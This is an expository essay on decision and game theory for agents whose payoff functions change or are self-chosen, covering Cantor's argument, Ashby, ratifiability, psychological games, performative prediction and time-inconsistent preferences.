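Suppose her outer standard gives 1 to any payoff function that scores B (careless work) above A (careful work) and 0 to any other, and that she then does whatever her new function ranks highest. Many functions, including (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 1), tie for best by this standard. The standard doesn't determine which of them she chooses, but they all rank B highest, so she does careless work even though her previous function ranked careful work higher.

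A vaguer wish would also leave her act undetermined. If she only wants to get rid of her current function, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both satisfy that wish, but a different act is best under each.

The perfectionist's wish is as much her own as her taste for careful work, so an "outer" standard need not come from anyone else. It only has to be one that the choice it judges can't alter. An agent can therefore choose how it scores its acts and still care which scores it chooses, so it doesn't follow from the agent's choice of payoff function that nothing is left to rank its choices.

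A defender of the argument can reply that the perfectionist might choose her higher-order preferences too. Each of her options would then consist of an act, a payoff function and a standard for payoff functions, and an optimizer would need yet another function to rank these triples. The same reply is available at every level. If there is a level beyond which the agent cannot choose, whatever lies beyond it is the outer standard and the problem can be well posed. If there is no such level, the score of an act depends on a function that depends on a standard that depends on another standard, and so on without end, so the act never gets a score. An endless hierarchy might still settle the choice if every available standard favoured A, but an agent free to choose its standards could also adopt ones that favour B.

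### Why some payoff functions have to be left out

Could one payoff function score everything the agent does, including its choice of payoff function? This would avoid the hierarchy. The most generous version gives the agent, for every payoff function over its acts, an act that installs that function. No set of acts can meet this description, by an argument that comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor:

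1. Suppose that some set of acts did meet it. Write *u*ₐ for the function that is in force after act *a*. For an act that installs nothing, this is the incumbent function.
2. Define a new function *d*. It gives act *a* a score of 0 if *u*ₐ gives *a* a score of 1, and otherwise gives *a* a score of 1.
3. Since *d* scores every act, it is a payoff function over the acts. Some act *b* must therefore install it.
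4. By its definition, *d* gives *b* a score of 0 if *d* gives *b* a score of 1, and otherwise gives *b* a score of 1. No function can do this, so no act installs *d*.

There are more payoff functions than acts, even if the only scores are 0 and 1. Two acts then have four possible payoff functions: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Four acts, one for each of these functions, have sixteen. Adding more acts widens the gap, and the proof also works for infinite sets.

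In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues make this point about policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. In their model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy. A policy responds to the history of past actions, which includes earlier selections of policies. If the agent could select any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent select policies by name and accept that some policies have no name.

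They suggest using computer programs as the names, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy. The agent can then adopt any policy that a program can express. If payoff functions are restricted in the same way, some programs must run forever without returning a score. This is because *d* is easy to program: run a program on its own name and return a different score. If every program always returned a score, *d* would be a program that disagrees with every program, including itself, which is impossible.

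Everitt and colleagues use another restriction, under which utility functions score only the agent's actions in the world and its observations, not its choices of utility function. The A/B example avoids Cantor's argument in the same way, since its functions score only A and B. Such a function can't penalize an agent simply for rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues see advantages in this, because some changes are useful (a program might rewrite itself to run faster) and it may be hard to write a function that permits only those changes.

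Requiring payoff functions to be continuous can also leave enough acts for every function to have its own. If the acts are the numbers from 0 to 1, there are exactly as many continuous payoff functions as acts. The function *d* still exists, but it is discontinuous, so it is not an allowed payoff function.

Cantor's argument shows that one description of the agent's power contradicts itself. It does not show whether an agent with a smaller menu of functions has an equilibrium. Even with a very small menu, A and B can tie as before. This happens if the agent can install only the function that gives every act a score of 1 and judges its options by the function it has chosen.

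### Ashby's argument about systems that reorganize themselves

A related argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1962) argued that no system can change its own organization, by which he meant the rule that takes each state of the system to the next. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the reasoning. If the rule varies with the system's own state, a longer rule that includes this variation describes the system correctly at all times and never changes. If the rule varies with something outside the system, the system isn't reorganizing *itself*, and redrawing the boundary to include the outside influence again gives a single unchanging rule.

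A machine stores two numbers, *x* and *k*. At each step it adds *k* to *x* and then doubles *k*. If *x* starts at 0 and *k* at 1, *x* goes 0, 1, 3, 7. Someone who sees only *x* would think the rule keeps changing, from "add 1" to "add 2" to "add 4", but a single rule for both numbers holds at every step: (*x*, *k*) becomes (*x* + *k*, 2*k*).

Ashby had earlier seemed to defend the opposite view. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) considered whether a strictly determinate machine could spontaneously change its internal organization, which many people had denied. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined the term "self-organizing system" to show that it could. The two papers are compatible if the change described in the 1947 paper is only apparent. As *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explains, a system can seem to change its organization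 when some of its variables stay constant for long periods and then jump. An observer who leaves those variables out sees the system follow one rule and then another.

Ashby also considered a narrower kind of self-organization, in which a machine changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He wrote, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in Berrisford, 2017, *More on self-organisation varieties*). A machine can appear to improve itself only when a second machine acts on it. Ashby's own model of adaptation, the homeostat, has this structure. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper describes a lower level that keeps a few essential variables within safe limits and an upper level that resets the lower level's connections at random when the variables leave those limits. The homeostat survives if the new connections work and otherwise fails.

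In the A/B example, the agent's scores are part of its state, like *k*, and the rule is whatever procedure reads the old scores and writes new ones. Ashby's argument implies that some such procedure stays the same while the scores change. That counts against the idea of an agent with nothing fixed about it, but an unchanging procedure is not in itself a standard of better and worse. For example, an agent could install (1, 0) on even days and (0, 1) on odd days. It would always follow the same rule, but it would do careful work one day and careless work the next, and would have no basis for preferring either day's scores.

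Ashby's narrower claim is more useful here, because a change from bad to good requires a test of what is good. The homeostat's test is whether its essential variables stay within their limits, and resetting the connections doesn't move those limits. In Berrisford's example, two tennis players can stop a match, agree on a different rule and start again, but while they discuss the rule they are not playing under it. The agent in the A/B example sets the scores and plays in a single move, so it is easier to miss that setting the scores needs its own standard.

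The same division of labour appears in *Dalek* (2026), which describes a software agent machine that can repair, rewrite and reproduce itself. In every experiment, tasks, specifications or diagnoses from outside the machine determined what it should change and whether the result was wanted.

How much Ashby's argument proves depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that most people don't mean by "self-organization" what Ashby meant. By any ordinary standard, a person who uses one part of her mind to change another has changed herself. Ashby's argument allows this, and implies only that some rule governs the change and that the change does not rewrite that rule.

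### Equilibrium without a best act

With no cap on scores, the agent has no best option, so it has no equilibrium if an equilibrium must consist of best replies. Milchtaich's *Best-Response Equilibrium* proposes a definition that drops this requirement.

In one of Milchtaich's examples, a buyer offers a price for an item that is worth 1 to the buyer and 0 to the seller. The seller accepts any price above zero. No offer is best for the buyer, because half of any positive offer would be better and an offer of zero would fail. Yet intuitively, the buyer should offer as little as possible. Milchtaich makes this idea precise by allowing a wider class of mixed strategies.

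Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that they add up over an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. Milchtaich requires this only for finitely many events. Consider a game with one player, whose payoff is any real number the player names. Milchtaich's strategy for this game gives probability 0 to every set of numbers that has an upper bound, so the chosen number exceeds any given number, such as a million, with probability 1. This is impossible with countably additive probabilities, because they would imply that the chosen number exceeds every whole number at once, which no number can do.

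For a single player, the definition looks at the supremum of the payoffs, which is the lowest ceiling that no payoff exceeds, or infinity if there is no ceiling. A strategy is a best-response equilibrium if, for every number below the supremum, the player has probability 0 of getting less than that number. Milchtaich proves that every one-player game has such an equilibrium:

1. Choose a sequence of acts whose payoffs approach the supremum.
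2. Give probability 0 to any set that contains only finitely many acts from the sequence, and probability 1 to any set that leaves out only finitely many.
3. Take any number below the supremum. Only finitely many acts in the sequence pay less than that number, so the player has probability 0 of getting less.

This theorem applies to the self-scoring agent as long as *W* gives each of its options a number. In one suitable sequence, the agent always does A and the scores are (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on. This produces an equilibrium in which the agent does A. In another, the agent always does B and the scores are (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on, which produces an equilibrium in which the agent does B. A sequence that alternates between the two produces an equilibrium that assigns no probability to either act, since each turns up infinitely often. Under Milchtaich's definition, the agent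 therefore has an equilibrium, but which one is indeterminate, and the definition still gives the agent no reason to do careful work instead of careless work.

Subtracting 0.5 per unit of score doesn't change this result. B starts 0.5 behind A, but the agent's total grows without limit with either act, so both still have equilibria.

Milchtaich treats these strategies as an outside observer's description of a choice and says players need not be able to carry them out. No agent could follow an instruction to write down a score higher than every number.

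With several players, even this kind of equilibrium may not exist. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players each name a whole number from 1 upwards. If player 1's number is higher, each player gets the number they named. Otherwise, a player gets 1 for naming 1 and nothing for naming any other number. Suppose player 2's strategy gives each number probability 0, so that it exceeds any number player 1 could name. Player 1 then does best to name 1, and player 2's best reply is also to name 1, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that player 2 names some number with positive probability. Player 1 can then gain without limit by naming ever higher numbers, so player 1's strategy must exceed any given number. But player 2 would then get whatever number they named and would also want to go ever higher, so they could not give any number positive probability. The game therefore has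 no best-response equilibrium.

### What survives of the argument

A self-scoring agent has an equilibrium if it judges its options by its incumbent payoff function, so the claim that such an agent never has one is false. But if the agent's choice extends to every standard that could rank its acts and payoff functions, and nothing outside the choice settles which standard applies, then no option is better or worse than another and the problem is ill-posed. This narrower claim is true, but it adds little to the point that an equilibrium requires something to rank the options.

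A more informative version concerns an agent that judges each option by the function it has chosen. Suppose that scores have a highest possible value, and that for every act the agent can install, without penalty, some function that gives the act that value. Then every act is part of a best option, because no option can be worth more than the highest value and every act has an option worth exactly that much. If scores have no upper limit and the agent can give any act any score, then no option is best. Under Milchtaich's definition, every act is instead part of some equilibrium.

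Both conditions in the capped version matter. A charge per unit of change breaks the tie in favour of A, as the cost example showed. A menu of functions also breaks the tie in favour of A if careful work can score 1 but careless work can never score more than 0.9.

Even when both conditions hold, a game with other players can have an equilibrium. Matching pennies, which player 1 wins if the coins differ, has none unless the players randomize. Suppose player 1 also chooses its own payoff function, with scores capped at 1, and judges its options by that function. If both players show heads and player 1 chooses a function that gives every outcome 1, player 1 can't do better and player 2 has won, so neither has a reason to change. This is an equilibrium without randomizing, even though player 1 loses by its original function.

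## Choices that are best under the payoff they bring about

The agent in the A/B example could attach any scores it liked to either act. More commonly, an agent's choice determines which payoff function it ends up with. For example, a novice who works carefully may come to value care, while one who cuts corners may come to value speed. A choice is *self-endorsing* if it is best under the payoff function it brings about. Such a choice is a fixed point of the map from a choice, through the payoff function it produces, to the best choice under that function.

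### Two options

Suppose that the agent's scores for A (careful work) and B (careless work) depend on which of them it does. A's score comes first in each pair:

| | Scores after doing A | Scores after doing B | Self-endorsing choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each act endorses itself** | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.8 | A and B |
| **Only A endorses itself** | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5 | A |
| **Neither act endorses itself** | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.3 | none |

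The test compares two scores from the same function, so it doesn't need a common scale for comparing scores from different functions. An agent needs such a scale if it judges each option by the function chosen with that option. But without a common scale, the test can't rank two choices that both pass it.

The test also doesn't take into account the agent's current payoff function. In the first row, an agent that now prefers careful work could do careless work, come to prefer it, and pass.

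In the last row, whichever act the agent chooses, it will wish it had chosen the other. Randomizing may help, although it never helps a lone agent whose payoff function is fixed. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent does A. An agent certain to do either act then prefers the other by 1. At *p* = 1/2 the two acts tie, so every mix of them is a best choice, including equal odds. This makes *p* = 1/2 self-endorsing.

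Now suppose that the agent prefers A by 1 when *p* is below 1/2, and prefers B by 1 otherwise. Then no value of *p* is self-endorsing. If *p* is below 1/2, the best choice is to do A for certain (*p* = 1), and if *p* is 1/2 or more, the best choice is to do B for certain (*p* = 0).

The two versions differ only in that the advantage varies continuously from 1 to −1 in the first, so it has to pass through 0, and jumps in the second, so it can skip 0. Nash's existence proof needs continuous payoffs for a similar reason. A sharing rule like Simon and Zame's would fix the second version by letting the advantage at exactly 1/2 take any value between 1 and −1. Setting it to 0 would make equal odds a solution.

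### Ratifiable acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test of this kind in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Informally, an act is *ratifiable* if it is optimal once chosen. Jeffrey's payoff table is fixed, but the agent's choice can change its view of which state of the world it is in, because the choice can be evidence about the state without influencing it.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. Write *V*(*B* & *K*) for the value of doing *B* in state *K*. The expected value of *B*, given that the agent does *A*, is

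*U*(*B* | *A*) = the sum over all states *K* of pr(*K* | *A*) × *V*(*B* & *K*).

Act *A* is ratifiable if *U*(*A* | *A*) is at least *U*(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*. Both sides use probabilities conditional on doing *A*, so the agent holds its evidence fixed while it compares acts.

Three problems about predictors show how the test works. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. An agent can take an opaque box alone (act 1) or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000 (act 2). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted act 1, and nothing if it predicted act 2. Skyrms adds a nice demon, who rewards the agent for acting as predicted, and a mean demon, who penalizes the agent for it. If the predictions are never wrong, the values are:

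| | Acts 1 and 2, given act 1 | Acts 1 and 2, given act 2 | Ratifiable acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 | $0 and $1,000 | act 2 |
| **Nice demon** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | both |
| **Mean demon** | −50 and 0 | 0 and −100 | neither |

Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem, but it earns $1,000, while taking only the opaque box earns $1,000,000. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against ratifiability as a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some favour taking one box because people who do so end up richer. Others reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

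With the nice demon, both acts are ratifiable, and the definition doesn't rank them. The agent's starting beliefs may favour the worse one. In Skyrms's version, the agent begins 90% sure that the demon has predicted act 1. If the agent treats the prediction as already settled, act 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and act 2 is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The agent would therefore choose act 1 and get 1, although an agent that chose act 2 would get 2.

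The mean demon leaves the agent with no ratifiable act, so a solution isn't guaranteed. Skyrms rules out mixed strategies in this problem. If the agent could toss a biased coin, and the demon could foresee the odds but not the outcome, there would be a solution. If the agent does act 1 with probability *p* and the demon predicts act 1 with the same probability, act 1 is worth −50*p* and act 2 is worth −100(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 2/3, where the agent loses about 33 on average.

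Ratifiability also connects individual choice with equilibrium in games. For each player, Skyrms treats the other players' acts as the state of the world. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if they all share the same probabilities, already know what they are going to do, and know that everyone will maximize expected value.

### Psychological games

In a psychological game, a player's payoff at the end of the game can depend on the players' beliefs about one another, which makes it possible to model emotions, reciprocity and concern for other people's opinions (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg 2019, *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*). The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg 2009) gives a more general version, in which the beliefs may be about choices, information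 or other beliefs.

For example, Ann will bring Bob either flowers or chocolates, and she wants to surprise him. She thinks Bob expects flowers with probability *p*. Her payoff from a gift is the probability Bob assigns to the other gift, so flowers are worth 1 − *p* to her and chocolates are worth *p*. In equilibrium the players' beliefs must be correct, so *p* is also the probability that Ann brings flowers. The advantage of flowers over chocolates is 1 − 2*p*, as in the first mixing example, so the only equilibrium is for Ann to choose each gift half the time.

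Suppose instead that surprise is all or nothing. Bob expects flowers if he thinks them at least as likely as chocolates, and otherwise expects chocolates. Ann gets 1 for an unexpected gift and 0 for an expected one. Because her payoff jumps as Bob's beliefs change, the game has no equilibrium, even though there are only two gifts and Ann can randomize. Nash's theorem doesn't cover payoffs that depend on beliefs. The existence theorem for psychological games does, but it requires payoffs to vary continuously with beliefs.

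A psychological game can have several equilibria. Suppose Bob can help Ann move house, which lowers his payoff by 1. If he stays at home, guilt lowers his payoff by 3*q*, where *q* is the probability he thinks Ann assigns to his helping. If he thinks she is sure he will come, staying at home would lower his payoff by 3, so he helps. If he thinks she is sure he won't, staying at home doesn't lower his payoff, so he stays. Both are equilibria, and so is helping with probability 1/3. Bob is better off in the equilibrium where Ann doesn't expect him, but Ann presumably prefers the one where he helps, so they would not agree on how to rank the equilibria by payoff.

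### Personal equilibrium

A similar loop can arise from what a person expects herself to do. In the psychological games of 1989, a player's payoff could depend only on beliefs about other players. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) lets it depend on the person's own recent expectations. Her payoff is the ordinary value of what she gets plus a sense of gain or loss relative to what she expected, with losses weighing more than gains of the same size. A plan is a *personal equilibrium* if she would still want to carry it out given the expectations it creates.

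Their main example is a pair of shoes that is worth 1 to a shopper. Suppose the price is 1.2, each gain adds its own size to her payoff, and each loss subtracts three times its size. Her payoffs are:

| | Buys | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to buy** | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| **Expected not to buy** | −2.8 | 0 |

If she expected to buy, not buying brings a loss of shoes (−3) and a gain of money (+1.2), for a total of −1.8. If she expected not to buy, buying brings an ordinary value of −0.2, plus a gain of shoes (+1) and a loss of money (−3.6), for a total of −2.8. Each plan is a personal equilibrium because departing from it would leave her worse off. With these weights, the same is true at any price from 0.5 to 2.

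At a price of 1.2, there is also an equilibrium in which she expects to buy with probability 7/11 and is indifferent between buying and not buying when she chooses. Kőszegi and Rabin call such equilibria unstable. If she expected to buy with a slightly higher probability, she would strictly prefer to buy.

An equilibrium exists if the set of available lotteries over outcomes is convex and compact. *Reference Dependence*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, says that one may not exist without further assumptions.

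Kőszegi and Rabin rank the equilibria by the payoff the person expects when she makes the plan, and call the best one the *preferred* personal equilibrium. In the table, not buying is worth 0 and buying is worth −0.2, so she should plan not to buy. They can make this comparison, even though the shopper's attitude to buying changes with her plan, because one fixed function scores every combination of outcome and expectation.

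The best plan overall may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the shoes will either be free or cost 0.5, with equal probability, and losses count nine times as much as gains. If the shopper planned never to buy and stuck to it, her payoff would be 0, but she would take the shoes if they were free. Planning to buy only if they are free isn't an equilibrium either, because she would then expect to have shoes with 50% probability, and at a price of 0.5 she would rather buy (−3.5) than go without (−4.5). The only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices, which gives her an expected payoff of −0.25, less than the 0 she would get if the shop were closed.

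### Whether repeated adjustment reaches a fixed point

A self-endorsing choice may exist without the agent ever finding it. A natural way to look for one is to make a choice, see what payoff function results, switch to the best choice under that function, and repeat. Suppose that the agent chooses a number, and that if its current choice is *x*, its best reply is 1 + *e*·*x*. For example, the payoff from a new choice *a* could be minus the square of its distance from 1 + *e*·*x*. The results from a starting point of 0 depend on *e*:

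| *e* | Fixed point | Successive choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … |
| 1 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, … |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the absolute value of *e*. With *e* = 0.5, the distance halves and the choices converge to 2. With *e* = 2, the distance doubles, so the agent moves away from −1 unless it starts there. With *e* = −1, the agent alternates between two points on either side of the fixed point, at the same distance from it.

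Limiting the choices to numbers from −10 to 10 makes the set of choices compact. When *e* = 1, a fixed point now exists, because an agent at 10 would like to move to 11 but can do no better than stay. When *e* = 2, there are three fixed points, at −10, −1 and 10, and an agent that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and then 10. Its payoff at 10 is −121, because 10 is 11 away from the ideal reply of 21. Repeated adjustment has therefore led to a self-endorsing choice that is much worse than the one at −1, where the agent would get 0, the highest possible payoff.

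### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study this kind of adjustment as *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. If the bank predicts a high risk, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The choice is a predictive model, and the payoff is the negative of its loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the outcomes. Deploying a model changes the data, and therefore how well every possible model would score.

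A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it brings about. This makes it a self-endorsing choice. Retraining means finding the model with the lowest loss on the current data, deploying it, and repeating with the new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under conditions on three quantities:

- The loss curves upwards by at least *α* as the model's parameters change. This property (strong convexity) gives each set of data one clearly best model.
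- The slope of the loss changes by at most *β* for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
- Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most *L*. The shift counts both how much of the data moves and how far.

If two models are a distance *D* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *LD*. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most *βLD*, and strong convexity limits the resulting change in the best model to *βLD*/*α*. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most *ρ* = *Lβ*/*α*. If *ρ* is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

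This theorem applies to the earlier example, where a model predicts the number *x* and the outcome is 1 + *e*·*x*. If the loss is half the squared error, then *α* and *β* are both 1, and *ρ* is the absolute value of *e*.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the model is a number *x* from −1 to 1, the outcome *y* is a small multiple of *x*, such as 0.01*x*, and the loss is *x* times *y*. For a fixed *y*, this loss has no curvature in *x*. The model *x* = 0 is stable. But if *x* starts at 0.5, *y* is positive, so the best model is −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next best model is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the model's effect on the outcome.

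Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the model is a number from 0 to 1, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 1 if the number is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The best reply to any number below 1/2 is 1, and the best reply to any other number is 0. No number is a best reply to itself because the outcome jumps at 1/2, much as Ann's all-or-nothing surprise does. If the loss is convex and continuous, the set of models is compact, and the data don't jump as the model changes, a stable model exists, though retraining may not converge to it.

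Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a credit-scoring simulation built on real credit records. They assumed that applicants would alter some of their details, at some loss to themselves, to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model, and diverged when they responded very strongly.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it brings about. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, because it is a best reply to the current data, and an optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a choice after considering how others will respond.

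One example in the 2020 paper is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for instance, that a forecast of 0.5 + *θ* makes the probability of heads 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. The stable forecast is 0.75, because it makes the probability of heads exactly 0.75. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, which makes the probability about 0.77. This forecast is further from the resulting probability, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.1875) because it makes the coin more predictable.

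Stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, and the model has only a weak effect on the data. In general, though, stable models can be far from optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point this out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* and propose minimizing the loss directly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be accurate about the odds of the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible loss. For example, suppose a bank run happens with exactly the probability a forecaster announces. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is then stable. A forecast of 1/2 has the largest expected squared error, 0.25, and forecasts of 0 and 1 have none.

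An agent that judged each option by the payoff function that comes with it would choose the optimal model. For the self-scoring agent, that comparison depended on arbitrary units. Here the units are common, because the same loss formula scores every model on the data that model brings about. The formula can settle whether a predictable bank run is better than an unpredictable one for the forecaster, but not for anyone else.

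### Results since 2020

Stable models can exist when *ρ* is above 1, but they may be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient method for either problem, so the difficulty is not specific to retraining. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

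Later work avoids the difficulty by letting the developer randomize over models. The developer repeatedly draws a model at random from a mixture and collects the data that model produces. The mixture is *stable* if, over many draws, no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data than the drawn models had. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how to build an approximately stable mixture from any no-regret learning algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The developer draws at random from all the models the algorithm has deployed. This mixture is approximately stable because the most that any single model could reduce the average loss equals the algorithm's average regret. The result holds even if a small change in the model can cause an abrupt change in the data.

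The example with a jump at 1/2 has no stable model, but it has approximately stable mixtures. If the developer predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.49 half the time, the outcome is 0 after the first prediction and 1 after the second, and the average squared error is about 0.255. The best single prediction for the pooled outcomes is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. Moving 0.49 closer to 0.5 makes the gap between these errors arbitrarily small, though never zero. This stability is weaker than that of a self-endorsing choice, because a developer who looked only at the data that followed a prediction of 0.49 would want to predict 1 instead.

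The no-regret method may require a developer to deploy a great many models, and a large platform might be able to release only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that needs far fewer. For a model with *d* parameters and a permitted gap of *ε*, the number of deployments grows roughly as *d* log(1/*ε*), rather than as a power of 1/*ε*. The loss has to be convex, but the data can respond to the model in any way, including abruptly. Abrupt responses can occur in medicine, for example, where doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can sharply change a patient's outcome.

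Farina and Perdomo also show that randomizing is unnecessary if the original conditions hold and *ρ* is at most 1. Averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture then gives a single model that is approximately stable, even when *ρ* is exactly 1 and retraining may cycle forever.

All these results assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that also change for outside reasons. Retraining can still bring the model closer to the current stable point, but that point moves between rounds, and a large outside shift can leave the model far from it again.

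### Zero-sum games whose payoffs evolve

In competitive games, play and payoffs can keep changing each other without ever settling. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) studies populations that compete in an environment their own behaviour changes. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a strategy earns more when the environment favours it. But the more the population uses a strategy, the less the environment comes to favour it, much as a food source declines when too many animals rely on it.

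The population follows *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Skoulakis and colleagues show that the environment changes according to the same equations as an additional player who does better by favouring strategies that the population isn't using. The system of changing payoffs is therefore equivalent to a larger game with fixed payoffs, in which the environment is one of the players. The equivalence concerns only how the environment changes, so it doesn't require the environment to have goals.

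Their main results apply if the larger game is zero-sum, possibly after rescaling the players' payoffs, and has an equilibrium in which every strategy has a positive probability. From almost any starting point, the population and the environment then return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely many times, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The system doesn't converge to the equilibrium, but this may not be due to the evolving payoffs, since replicator dynamics also cycle in many zero-sum games with fixed payoffs.

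Returning can take a very long time. In one simulation, Skoulakis and colleagues used the strategies of 64 players to colour the pixels in a picture of Pikachu. A rough version of the picture came back within several hundred steps, but a clearer one took more than 100,000.

If the larger game has only one equilibrium of this kind, each player's average strategy and average payoff over time approach their equilibrium values. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the population plays each strategy a third of the time on average, but it may play mostly rock at one moment and mostly paper at another.

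## One person whose preferences change over time

A person who resolves to start saving next year may find, when next year comes, that she would rather spend. No single payoff function accounts for all her decisions, even though she didn't choose to change her preferences. Economists usually model her as a series of selves, one for each date at which she makes a decision. Each self is a separate player with its own fixed payoff function over the whole course of events, but it controls only the acts at its own date. An earlier self can't change what a later self wants (an agent with that power is a different problem), but it can often limit what the later self can do.

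The idea goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. At date *τ*, his consumer values a plan by adding up, over every date *t*,

*λ*(*t* − *τ*) × *u*(*C*(*t*), *t*).

Here *C*(*t*) is consumption at date *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it brings, and *λ* is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. As time passes, *τ* increases, so the weight on each date changes.

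Strotz proved that a consumer of this kind always confirms her earlier plans only if the weights shrink by the same ratio with each step of delay. If the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.25 for the year after, next year counts twice as much as the year after, and it will still count twice as much when it arrives. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the two later years count equally now, but next year will count twice as much as the year after once it arrives.

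### Naive, precommitted and consistent plans

Suppose a bond pays 4 if its owner cashes it this year, 7 if she cashes it next year and 12 if she waits until the year after. Each year, she values money received that year in full and any later money at half. This year the three payments are worth 4, 3.5 and 6 to her, so she wants to wait for the 12. Next year she will value the 7 at 7 and the 12 at 6, so she will want to cash the bond then.

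A *naive* owner makes the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. She keeps the bond to get the 12, but changes her mind a year later and takes 7. Strotz calls such people "spendthrifts".

A *precommitted* owner prevents her later self from changing the plan, for example by signing away the right to cash the bond early, and gets 12. Strotz begins his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up, and adds more ordinary cases such as Christmas savings clubs. He took his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

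A *consistent* planner can't bind herself, so she rejects every plan that she wouldn't follow and chooses the best one left. Working backwards, she sees that next year she would take 7 rather than wait for 12, so she rules out waiting for 12. That leaves 4 now or 7 next year. The 7 is worth only 3.5 to her today, so she cashes the bond now.

The naive owner and the consistent planner have the same payoffs and differ only in what they expect. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows how to tell them apart from their choices alone. Suppose next year's self no longer has the option of waiting for 12. That self would have taken 7 anyway, so the consistent planner values the bond's later payments at 3.5 with or without the option. The naive owner's valuation falls from 6 to 3.5. The paper shows that, when choices are finite and each self chooses by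 some consistent ranking, the only testable implication of correct expectations is that a person is indifferent to losing options she would not have chosen.

### When no plan is best

Working backwards always produces a consistent plan when there are finitely many options and a rule for breaking ties. If there are infinitely many options, a tie can leave an earlier self without a best choice.

Suppose an earlier self decides how much to prepare for a project, choosing a number *x* from 0 to 1. A later self either goes ahead (*a* = 1) or drops it (*a* = 0). The earlier self's payoff is *a* − *x*, so it wants the project done with as little preparation as possible. The later self's payoff is *a*(*x* − 1/2), so it goes ahead if *x* is above 1/2, drops the project if *x* is below 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2.

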